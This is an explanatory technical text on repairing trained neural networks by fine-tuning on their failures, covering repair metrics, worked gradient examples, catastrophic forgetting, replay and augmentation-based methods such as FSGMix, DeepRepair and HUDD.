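# Repairing Neural Networks by Fine-Tuning on Their Failures

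## Buggy inputs, repair and the measures of success

Neural network repair means correcting particular errors in a trained network. The simplest tool is fine-tuning, which trains the network further on a small dataset built around the errors. Removing the errors is often easier than preserving the network's other answers. In most networks, every answer depends on all of the internal numbers, so a change made for one input can spoil the answers to others.

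*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) illustrates why a network might need repair. It restricts SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, to nine categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network correctly classifies 93.6% of the roughly 500 official validation images for those categories, but only 18.6% of 752 other photographs of the same categories, where random guessing would get about 11%. These 752 photographs are unaltered and come from Natural Adversarial Examples, a dataset of images that modern classifiers commonly get wrong. For example, the network labels a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

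A buggy input is one on which the trained network gives a wrong or forbidden output. The roughly 610 photographs that SqueezeNet gets wrong are all buggy inputs. An output is forbidden if it breaks a rule the network has to obey. For example, a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions should never advise a turn towards the other aircraft. People can find buggy inputs by testing, from complaints after release, or with a verifier, a program that checks such a rule over a whole region of inputs.

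### What a network computes and how it learns

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The SqueezeNet above has 727,626 of them. The formula is arranged in layers, and each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier ends in one output per category, and its answer is the category with the largest output.

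The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is. Its gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times over many examples.

Sotoudeh and Thakur use a toy network small enough to work through by hand. For inputs x above zero, it computes f(x) = −ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(x − 1), with w = 1, so f(0.5) = −0.5 and f(1.5) = −1. They want an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Suppose we train only w, using only the first point, with a target of −0.9 and squared error as the loss. The loss is (−0.5 + 0.9)² = 0.16 and its slope in w is −0.4, so one step at a learning rate of 0.5 raises w from 1 to 1.2. This moves the output at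 0.5 to −0.6, closer to the desired range. But the output at 1.5 also depends on w, so it moves from −1 to −1.3, farther from its desired range, even though that point wasn't used in training.

### The repair problem

In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) define the basic task as taking a network f and buggy inputs x₁, …, x_L with correct outputs y₁, …, y_L, and finding a modified network f′ such that f′(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. A classifier doesn't need exact equality, only a higher output for the correct category than for any other. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) write this weaker condition as l ≤ 0, where l is the log-probability of the network's top answer minus that of the desired answer. The difference reaches zero exactly when the desired answer is on top. Their simplest editor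 takes gradient steps on l until the condition is met or it reaches a fixed maximum number of steps.

The condition is too weak on its own. A lookup table that overrides the network's output on the listed inputs would satisfy it, and Sinitsin and colleagues note that practitioners do use such tables. But a table doesn't help when the same object is seen from another viewpoint or the same sentence is reworded. A network that got the listed inputs right and everything else wrong would also satisfy the condition, so a second requirement is that f′ should differ little from f apart from the fix.

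Researchers disagree about what "little" should mean. Sotoudeh and Thakur look for the repair that changes the weights least, because standard optimization software can then solve the problem. Fu and Li object that the change in weights is a poor measure of the change in behaviour, since changing a single weight can move outputs everywhere, as in the toy network above. They minimize the largest difference between the outputs of f and f′ over all inputs, and also require that correct regions next to the repaired one stay correct. Sinitsin and colleagues count the inputs in a control set whose predicted class changes after the edit. That count is closer to what a user notices, but it treats a lucky correction and a new mistake alike.

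### Retraining, fine-tuning and editing

The obvious remedy for buggy inputs is to retrain the network on the full training set with those inputs added. This is often infeasible because training takes too long or the original data is unavailable. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that SqueezeNet, a small network, takes days or weeks to train on state-of-the-art hardware. The data may be private medical records or a company's intellectual property, it may have been lost, or privacy rules may require a company to delete it. Fu and Li add the case of a network bought from a third party, where the buyer never had the training data. Even when retraining is possible, it can change the network arbitrarily and introduce new errors.

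Fine-tuning avoids most of this expense. It starts from the trained weights and needs only a small dataset, which can be collected after the errors are found. But the network is more likely to forget what it learned from the larger set. The result also depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so, as Sotoudeh and Thakur point out, a failed run doesn't show that fine-tuning can't work, because other settings might have succeeded.

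Direct weight editing sets chosen weights to new values instead of using general training. One example is NeuRecover, a method from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, use a simplified version that first looks for weights with a strong influence on the failed images and little on the correct ones. It then searches for better values by particle swarm optimization, in which many candidate settings move together towards the best found so far. Other editing methods use a constraint solver to choose the values. Direct editing overlaps with fine-tuning, because some methods pick out a few suspicious weights and then train only those by gradient steps.

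All of these change a trained model. Repairing the training code is a separate task, and a correct training program can still produce a network that mistakes squirrels for sea lions. AutoTrainer, for instance, detects and corrects problems in the training program, so *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of its comparison.

### Five measures and a table of counts

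When a network is repaired, its answer to any input with a known correct answer stays right, becomes right, becomes wrong or stays wrong. Here are invented counts for one repair on four sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Stay right | Become right | Become wrong | Stay wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 18 | 76 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Similar inputs, held out | 36 | 84 | 4 | 76 | 200 |
| Unlike inputs | 900 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 1,000 |
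| Ordinary test set | 870 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 1,000 |

**Efficacy** is the share of the repair set (the inputs used for the repair, with their correct outputs) that the repaired network gets right. Here it is (18 + 76)/100 = 94%. A repair set may include inputs that the original network already got right, so efficacy can be above zero before the repair. If all 752 difficult photographs form the repair set, SqueezeNet gets 18.6% of them right before any repair.

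**Generalization** is the gain in accuracy on inputs that resemble the repair set but were not in it. In the second row, accuracy rises from 40/200 to 120/200, a gain of 40 percentage points. Whoever measures generalization has to decide which inputs count as similar, and sometimes there is no good answer. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not assemble a generalization set for their photographs because the photographs have no feature in common. The choice was easy for a second network, which reads handwritten digits and fails when the images are foggy. They used 10,000 other foggy digits.

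**Drawdown** is how much accuracy falls after a repair on inputs unlike those repaired. In the third row, accuracy falls from 94% to 91%, so the drawdown is 3 points. The word also has an older meaning, which still causes confusion. Sinitsin and colleagues averaged the absolute change in test error over many separate edits, so an edit that improved the network also added to the total. By that measure, plain gradient descent on a standard image classifier had a drawdown of 3.8 points per edit, where each edit changed the label of a single image.

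**Repair rate** is the share of the original network's errors on held-out test inputs that the repaired network corrects. In the last row, the repair fixes 30 of 100 such errors, so the rate is 30%. The formula that You and colleagues print divides by all test inputs instead. But they report repair rates above 20% for a digit classifier that gets only 2.1% of test images wrong, which makes sense only if they divided by the number of errors.

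**Negative flip rate** is the share of all test inputs that were right before the repair and are wrong after it. In the last row it is 30/1,000, or 3%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined it in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) for replacing an old image classifier with a new one. *Retention* is the share of initially right answers that stay right after the repair, here 870/900, or 96.7%. Because the denominators differ, a negative flip rate of 3% is not quite equivalent to a retention of 97%.

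### Why accuracy hides the damage

In the table, accuracy on the ordinary test set is 90% both before and after the repair, even though 60 answers changed. The change in accuracy depends only on the number of inputs fixed minus the number broken, which can be zero however large the two counts are. Drawdown also measures only the net change. In the third row, the repair broke 40 answers and fixed 10, which gives a drawdown of 3 points.

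Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If the differences split evenly, swapping one copy for the other turns about 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong while accuracy stays the same. Replacing AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with ResNet-152 cuts the error sharply but still produces about 3% negative flips.

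Fine-tuning also turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, though it should change fewer answers than separate training runs do because it starts from the old weights. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model, on 256 medical questions at a low learning rate and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

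Whether such exchanges matter depends on whether one right answer can replace another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that for factual knowledge it cannot, since a model that learns one president's name and forgets another's has the same score but a new gap in its knowledge. Users also learn where a system fails. You and colleagues give the example of doctors who know the habits of an old diagnostic model and are caught out by mistakes it never used to make. Nakagawa and colleagues found that some industrial users require only that overall accuracy not fall, while others require that every case the model already gets right in the class under repair stay right. When they repaired a classifier of car images that struggled with partly hidden cars, they met the first requirement but not the second.

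Some right answers on multiple-choice tests are lucky guesses, so some negative flips happen by chance. Two models that guess at random on yes/no questions will show 25% negative flips even though no ability was lost. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect, (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′), where k is the number of options and a and a′ are the accuracies before and after. If the last row of the table came from four-option questions, the estimate would be 0.33%, a small part of the 3%. The formula assumes that the guesses before and after are independent. A lightly fine-tuned model probably repeats most of its old guesses, so the correction would subtract too much.

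### How repair became a research subject

The worry about forgetting is much older than the idea of repair. Sinitsin and colleagues trace it to Ratcliff's 1990 work on what became known as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at older tasks after learning a new one. In 1995 Robins proposed mixing examples from the earlier tasks into the training. In 2016 Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which updates each weight according to how important it was to the old tasks. This work concerned whole tasks learned one after another. Repair deals with scattered errors within a task that the network otherwise does well, but it carries the same risk of forgetting and uses many of the same remedies.

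Repair became a distinct research problem around 2019. Apricot, published that year, trains extra models on subsets of the training data and moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the extra models that get a failing input right. In 2020, Sinitsin et al. wrote that, as far as they knew, the fast correction of single mistakes received little academic attention. That changed quickly. You et al. collected 36 methods for fixing trained models, 35 of them from 2019 to 2024. Most came from software engineering and formal verification, where "bug", "patch" and "regression" were already common terms. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how the negative flip rate has also been used on language models, to measure what a version update or training on human preferences has broken.

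You et al. had to drop 19 of the 35 methods that passed the date filter because they could not reproduce or adapt them. They also cite an interview study in which practitioners gave two reasons why industry does not use these methods. First, researchers had tested them on different data under different rules, sometimes using part of the test set for the repair itself. Second, practitioners feared that the methods optimize for correct answers at the expense of everything else a deployed model has to do.

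## How training on one input changes the answers to others

A short formula predicts how much a single small gradient step on a buggy input will change the output at every other input.

### One gradient step

Take a network with a single output f(x) and a buggy input b. The loss at b depends on the output there, and ℓ′ is its slope, the rate at which the loss rises as f(b) rises. The parameter gradient ∇f(x) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the output at x changes as that weight increases. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at b is ℓ′ · ∇f(b), so a gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights θ by

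Δθ = −η · ℓ′ · ∇f(b)

When the weights change by a small Δθ, the output at another input x changes by about ∇f(x) · Δθ, the inner product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). Substituting Δθ gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η · (∇f(x) · ∇f(b)) · ℓ′

This is a first-order approximation. It treats each output as a straight-line function of the weights and ignores terms that shrink with η².

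The learning rate scales every change equally, and the loss slope ℓ′ sets the strength and direction of the correction for the error at b. Only the inner product depends on x. It is large and positive when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on different weights or when the effects cancel. When it is negative, lowering the output at b raises the output at x. The table of these inner products for all pairs of inputs is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny weight update.

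Dividing the change at x by the change at b removes both η and ℓ′:

change in f(x) / change in f(b) ≈ (∇f(x) · ∇f(b)) / (∇f(b) · ∇f(b))

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) derive the same relation for language models. The ratio is the share of the repair that carries over to x. It doesn't contain the learning rate, so to first order, fixing b with a smaller learning rate takes more steps but does the same total damage.

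### A classifier with two weights

The formula is exact for a linear classifier. Let the score be w · x with weights w = (1, 0) and no bias, where a positive score means class A. The parameter gradient at x is x. The buggy input b = (0.5, 1) should have a negative score, but its score is 0.5. If the learning rate times the loss slope is 0.48, the step subtracts 0.48b from the weights, which gives w′ = (0.76, −0.48).

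| Input | Correct sign | Inner product with b | Score before | Score after | Score with w = (0.1, −1), bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = (0.5, 1) | negative | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| p = (1, 0.2) | positive | 0.7 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.8 |
| q = (0.4, 0.9) | positive | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.128 | 0.04 |
| r = (1, −0.5) | positive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The step fixes b and breaks q. The score of r doesn't change, because its inner product with b is zero, and the score of p changes but has enough margin to stay correct. No learning rate could fix b without breaking q. For b's score to become negative, it has to fall by more than 0.5. The score of q falls 1.1/1.25 = 0.88 times as far, so it drops by more than 0.44, which exceeds its margin of 0.4.

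The same mechanism produces generalization. Another class B input, at (0.4, 1.1), also starts with a score of 0.4, and the step moves its score to −0.224, which classifies it correctly. This input is close to q, and the only difference that matters is that its score needed to change.

In this example, no weights without a bias can get all four inputs right. Because 82b = 5p + 90q, the scores at b, p and q always satisfy the same equation, so b must score positive whenever p and q both do. The classifier lacks the capacity for this repair, however it is trained.

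Adding a bias removes this obstacle, as the last column of the table shows. But gradient steps on b alone still don't reach a solution from w = (1, 0) and a bias of zero. The parameter gradient now has an extra entry of 1 for the bias, which raises the inner product of b with itself to 2.25 and that of b with q to 2.1. Fixing b requires subtracting more than 0.5/2.25 = 0.222 times its parameter gradient, but q stays right only if the multiple is below 0.4/2.1 = 0.190. The equation above also shows that any solution needs a positive bias, and every step on b lowers the bias. The conflict here comes from the path gradient descent takes. Training on all four inputs together could find a solution, because errors at q would raise the bias again.

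### Networks with many weights and outputs

A classifier with several categories has one output for each, so the slope ℓ′ becomes a list. Yi Ren (2025) explains in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this list is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. SqueezeNet labels the photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence, so the entry for sea lion is 0.99 and the entry for fox squirrel is close to −1. For a photograph that the network labels correctly with 99% confidence, no entry is larger than 0.01 in size. Training on a confidently wrong input therefore pushes the network's outputs about a hundred times as hard as training on one it has already learned well.

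In an experiment on handwritten digits, Yi Ren took one large training step on an image of a 4. The step raised the probability of the label "4" on an image of a 9, which looks similar, and hardly changed the prediction for a 0. Over longer training, the sizes of the inner products changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable after the first 30 or so passes through the data.

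In language models, how similar two inputs look to a person is a poor guide to whether training on one will change the answer to the other. After Jin and Ren corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a quiz question about research methods, the model wrongly said that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. The correction had lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates" on the quiz question by 3.38 and 3.78, which did no harm there because neither word was a plausible answer. About a tenth of that change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the scores fell by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had led "not" by only 0.07, so its larger drop changed the answer.

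Limited capacity is a less likely cause of such flips when a network has millions of weights. If the parameter gradients for a list of inputs are linearly independent, a small change in the weights can produce any desired small change in their outputs, including a change at b alone. Gradient steps on b generally don't make that weight change, because b alone determines their direction. Most conflicts in a large network should therefore be avoidable, at least for a short list of inputs, which is why replaying old data or constraining the step can help.

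### Why forgetting becomes catastrophic

During the original training, a falling score at q would have raised the loss there and produced a gradient that pushed the score back up. Fine-tuning on b alone removes that gradient, so the side effects of successive steps add up with nothing to reverse them. This is the basic explanation of catastrophic forgetting. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) gives the corresponding condition for whole datasets. A small step on new data lowers the average loss on old data if the two loss gradients have a positive inner product, and raises it if the inner product is negative.

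However, a well-trained network is near a minimum of its old loss, where the gradient of that loss is close to zero, so the first-order estimate of forgetting is also close to zero. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on one task and then on another, with no protection against forgetting the first. The loss on the first task rose sharply. The first-order estimate captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted an improvement, while a second-order estimate matched the early part of the rise well.

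The formula can correctly predict the change in an output even when the first-order estimate of the change in loss is wrong. Suppose the loss is squared error and the output at q already equals its target of 0.4 before the step on b. The loss at q and its gradient are then both zero. The step lowers the output at q by 0.528, exactly as the formula predicts, and the loss at q rises to 0.528² = 0.279. A first-order estimate omits this increase because the increase is the square of the change in the output.

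Near a minimum of the old task's loss, moving the weights raises that loss by about half the squared distance moved, times the loss's curvature in that direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses this approximation to argue for pretraining that flattens the loss. Most directions in a trained network are already nearly flat, so a random change in the weights does little harm, but fine-tuning does much more. Peng and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the new task's weight update lay along the 0.06% of directions where the old task's loss curved most steeply. They estimated that this alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse.

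They trace it to the weight matrices learned on the old task, which pass signals mainly along a few directions. The new gradients and the curvature of the old loss both depend on these matrices, so both concentrate in the same small part of weight space. Their proof covers only deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs or other non-linear functions. In linear networks, the effect is minimal with one layer and appears with two. They also observed it in non-linear networks, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. However, they studied switches between whole tasks, and a repair set of a few dozen inputs may behave differently.

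If direction matters this much, the distance the weights move should predict the damage poorly. *MixSD* (2026) checked this on about 40 fine-tuned checkpoints at each of three language model sizes. Forgetting had correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 with distance, and of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 with a measure of how much the update followed sensitive directions. This supports Fu and Li's objection to repairs that merely minimize the change in weights, although correlations of this size leave much of the forgetting unexplained.

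### Learning rate, stopping point and small repair sets

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights after the answer is right. In the bias-free example, if training stops when the score at b reaches −0.1, only q becomes wrong. If it continues until the score at b reaches −2, the weights become (0, −2) and the score at p falls to −0.4, so p becomes wrong too, and no other answer is corrected.

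One response is to stop training as soon as the model ranks the desired answer first, as the simplest editor of Sinitsin and colleagues does. This leaves b with almost no margin, so the next repair can easily undo it. When Jin and Ren fixed errors in language models one after another, more than 95% of the fixes worked immediately, but in the FLAN-T5 models with plain fine-tuning, only 67% to 83% still worked by the end of the sequence.

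Stopping late also encourages overfitting, where the network memorizes the repair set without learning anything that carries over to similar inputs. Yi Ren trained a small network on 5,000 artificial points from three classes with known class probabilities. When a point's label disagreed with those of its neighbours, training on the neighbours first moved its prediction towards the true probabilities. Once the network had learned the neighbours, their influence faded and the prediction moved towards the point's own label. Partway through training, most predictions were close to the true probabilities, but by the end the network had nearly memorized the labels. A small repair set provides few neighbours, so memorization probably starts sooner, and efficacy can reach 100% while generalization stays low.

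Direct preference optimization is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. If it runs too long, even the better answers, which it is supposed to encourage, become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an explanation for this.

The learning rate matters more in practice than the first-order formula suggests. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two language models facts about 200 invented authors. The last column of the table shows the average change in score on four general benchmarks, in percentage points.

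| Model and learning rate | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, standard rate | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, small rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, before fine-tuning | 52.8% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, standard rate | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, small rate | 69.5% | −1.4 |

With the small learning rate, Qwen3-4B gained 41% as much accuracy on the new facts as it did with the large rate, and lost 16% as much elsewhere. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 55% and 16%. If the loss grew in proportion to the gain, the two percentages would be about equal for each model. The gap suggests that large steps do extra harm, although accuracy is a crude measure of how far outputs move.

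Prashant and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the old loss can rise in one step. For small steps, the limit is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. A misclassified input with two possible answers has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, because its correct answer has a probability of one half or less. Confident errors have much higher losses, so the first steps of a repair carry the highest risk of forgetting. A schedule that takes smaller steps while the loss is high brought Qwen3-4B to 83.3% on the new facts with almost no change on the general benchmarks. The limit does not depend on the direction of the step, so actual forgetting can be far below it.

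### Where the first-order picture fails

The formula assumes that the parameter gradients stay the same while the weights move. A ReLU can break this assumption abruptly. The toy network from the previous section can be written as f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(v·x − 1), with v = 1. At x = 0.75, the second ReLU receives −0.25 and outputs zero, so the gradient with respect to v is zero and, by the formula, changing v has no effect. This holds until v reaches 4/3, but at v = 2 the second ReLU outputs 0.5, and f(0.75) has risen from −0.75 to −0.25. The same weight sets both the linear function on each region and the boundaries between regions, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling.

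In large language models, the inner products also take a great deal of computation, since each output needs its own gradient. Jin and Ren tried a substitute that takes less computation because it uses only the last layer. They scored its forecasts of forgotten answers by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect forecast. On the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, the score was 68 when they fine-tuned only the last layer and 13 when they fine-tuned all the weights. The low score reflects a flaw in the substitute more than in the formula, because the last layer supplies only part of the inner product.

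*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) provides a more direct test. Su and Zhang fine-tuned language models by adding small trainable matrices to frozen weights, and tracked each fact's margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. They built a first-order model by changing the weights slightly and measuring how the margins responded. Its predictions for other small weight changes correlated with the actual margin changes at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on this first-order model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the approximation. They also prove that local measurements cannot, in general, determine the effects of larger weight changes, because two systems can behave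 identically near the starting weights and differ completely farther away.

Measuring how much responses drifted during a trial run helped identify facts that would not be forgotten. Su and Zhang first calculated limits on the probability of forgetting without accounting for drift. These limits failed in 14 of 112 experimental settings, and every fact on which they failed had a drift at least as large as its margin's distance from a boundary just above zero. Facts whose drift was smaller than this distance survived all 44,976 checks on new runs, but they made up only 31% of the facts, and most of the others survived too. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern after seeing part of the data, and their 43 confirmatory settings produced only three failing facts, so the evidence for where the failures occur is weaker than it appears from the totals.

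All of these runs lasted 40 or 80 plain gradient steps on small batches. With Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

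## Which data to fine-tune on

Fine-tuning on only a buggy input does nothing to stop the scores of old inputs from falling. Adding old inputs to the training data counteracts this, and adding inputs that resemble the buggy one helps the fix generalize. Some repair methods need only the failures, while others need the full training set or thousands of new images. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, of which 10,000 form the official test set.

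### Buggy inputs alone

Fixing the inputs in the repair set is usually easy. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned SqueezeNet on 100, 200, 400 and then all 752 of their difficult photographs, and each time the resulting network classified every photograph in the repair set correctly.

Fine-tuning a network on some of its failures may not repair similar ones, even when they have a common cause. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 test photographs with one fixed mixture of rotation, contrast and brightness changes. They collected the photographs that a trained network then got wrong and fine-tuned the network on 1,000 of them. It then classified 13.7% of the remaining failures correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten categories.

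### Replaying old training data

Replay mixes old training examples into the repair data. When Ren and colleagues added the 50,000 original training images to the 1,000 failures, the repair rate rose from 13.7% to 15.4%. The larger set also meant about 51 times as many gradient steps at the same batch size, so longer training may explain part of the gain. They tested only on images that the original network got wrong, so their results don't show how well replay preserved answers that were already correct.

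The ratio of old to buggy inputs affects which of them improve first. Suppose we train the previous section's two-weight classifier, with a bias, using cross-entropy on the buggy input b and the old input q. If q gets 80% of the weight in the loss, the first step raises both scores, which protects q but makes b worse. If each gets half, both scores fall, which helps b and hurts q. But as an input gets worse, its loss grows, and so does its influence on later steps. Some weights get both inputs right, so small steps will eventually find such weights at any fixed ratio. The ratio changes how long this takes and which inputs the classifier gets wrong along the way. Without a bias, the classifier can't get b, q and the other old input p all right, and the ratio helps determine which of them stay wrong.

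Early in fine-tuning, the failures have more influence than their number suggests. With 50 old images for every failure, confident failures would at first supply about two thirds of the total gradient at the outputs, since each produces a gradient about a hundred times as large as a confidently right answer does. As the network learns the failures, their share of the gradient falls towards their share of the images, one in 51. Ren and colleagues compared this ratio only with no replay, so their results don't show which ratio works best.

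If the old data is still available, replaying a small sample of it takes less storage than keeping the full set, but protects only the behaviour that the sampled examples exercise.

### Augmented data that imitates the failures

Augmentation makes new training examples by altering existing ones while keeping their labels. AugMix, a general augmentation method, randomly alters an image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and blends the results with the original. It trains the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar predictions for the original and two altered copies. Two repair methods from 2020 build on AugMix and use the network's failures to decide which alterations to apply.

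Ren and colleagues call theirs few-shot guided mixing, or FSGMix. It takes the trained network, the training set, a few labelled failures and a list of alterations. Their list had seven entries, made from contrast adjustment, rotation, solarizing (which inverts bright pixels) and combinations of these. The method has four steps:

1. For each failing image, make all seven altered versions and blend them with adjustable weights. Keep the network fixed and change the blending weights by gradient descent until the network classifies the blend correctly.
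2. Collect the weights from all the failures, which gives 1,000 lists of seven numbers.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to these lists. This describes the distribution as a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, from which a program can draw new lists.
4. For each training image, draw two lists of weights and make two blends. Then fine-tune the network with the AugMix loss.

The first step finds alterations that make a failing image recognizable, so the distribution describes what fixes the failures rather than what causes them. Applying the same alterations to ordinary images probably helps because the loss trains the network to treat an image and its blend alike. If this carries over to a failing image, the network gives it the same answer as its recognizable blend.

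FSGMix reached a repair rate of 26.9% with the failures alone and 27.2% with the training set added, so it needs replay less than plain fine-tuning does. Nearly three quarters of the similar failures stayed wrong, even though Ren and colleagues had created the failures with the same seven alterations that FSGMix used to repair them. When they degraded the images with other random mixtures of the seven, the repair rate fell to between 19% and 23%. Failures that no mixture of these alterations can undo would probably be even harder to repair.

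*DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) uses style transfer to give training images the visual style of the failures while keeping their content, so nobody has to list the right alterations in advance. For example, a training photograph of a dog can take on the haze of a foggy photograph that the network misclassified, and still carry the label "dog".

DeepRepair takes the trained network, its training set and a collection of failing images. It first groups the failures by k-means clustering, which assigns each image to the nearest of a chosen number of centres (Yu and colleagues used five). It then picks failing images as style references and transfers their styles to training images. Some of these images also get one or two ordinary alterations, and others get only ordinary alterations, which stops the network from fitting one style too closely. Finally, DeepRepair fine-tunes the network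 with the AugMix loss. The network is not trained on the failing images themselves, so their labels serve only to establish that it got them wrong.

The clustering is meant to favour typical failures. Yu and colleagues make an image's chance of selection proportional to 1 − d/D, where d is its distance from the centre of its group and D is the sum of these distances across the group. As printed, the formula hardly favours typical images. In a group of 200, an image at the centre gets a weight of 1, and an image twice as far out as the average gets 0.99. The version with clustering still beat uniform selection in 33 of 45 comparisons, often by a few points or less.

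Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on three networks with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, blur and digital noise, and found no loss of accuracy on clean images. But when Song, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AIREPAIR*, ran it on three other CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell on two. Much of DeepRepair's benefit may also come from varied training images in general, rather than from the failures themselves. On one of the original three networks, a repair for one corruption improved accuracy about as much on the others. On another, plain AugMix did better than DeepRepair on at least eight of the 15 corruptions. DeepRepair also offers little for failures that have no distinctive look, such as objects seen from unfamiliar angles.

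### Choosing new data to label

A deployed system often produces far more images than anyone can label. The remaining approach is to pick a small number that are likely to help, pay people to label them, and train on the labeled images.

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) worked with IEE, which makes sensors for car interiors, to develop a method called HUDD. One of their networks classifies pictures of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions. The engineers wanted to know why it misclassified 5,371 of the 132,630 simulated images in a test set.

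HUDD groups errors by how the network reached them. For each misclassified image, it starts with the score of the category the network chose and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it divides every unit's score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. The result is an internal heatmap, a table of how much each unit in a layer mattered to the answer. Heatmaps of inner layers tend not to reflect details such as the background, so two pictures that look different can have similar heatmaps.

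HUDD then measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that adds least to the variation within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

The 5,371 gaze errors fell into 16 clusters, so engineers who look at five images from each see 80 images instead of thousands. In some clusters, the eyelid hid most of the pupil, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Fahmy and colleagues also checked the clusters against the simulator's settings for the three networks where this was possible. For two of them, more than 85% of the clusters matched a plausible cause of error that the researchers had listed in advance. For the third, which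 detects closed eyes, 57% did.

To repair the network, HUDD assigns each image in a large, new, unlabelled set to the cluster with the most similar heatmaps. Each cluster has a quota equal to 30% of the number of test errors in it. For the gaze network, engineers would have to label 1,615 of 72,500 new images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of error count as much as common ones. It then trains the network from its existing weights on these images and the full original training set, which acts as replay.

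The quotas are based on the assumption that the new images contain the same causes of error in the same proportions as the test set. If a cause is missing from the new images, HUDD fills the quota with the nearest images it has, which may not help. Some errors need a different remedy. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no category. Fine-tuning doesn't add categories, so the engineers would have to add one themselves. A later description of the tool, *HUDD* (2022), suggests that borderline cases might also need an extra camera at a different angle.

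*HybridRepair* (Li, Chen and Xu, 2022) also starts from plentiful unlabelled data, but trains on some images that nobody labels. According to You and colleagues, it finds regions where training data is sparse and has people label new images there. It also uses semi-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by treating its own confident predictions as labels. Ordinary semi-supervised methods try to use all the unlabelled images, but HybridRepair uses only a selection, because images from the field can differ from the original training data. A network's predictions are less reliable on unfamiliar images, and training on a wrong prediction reinforces the error.

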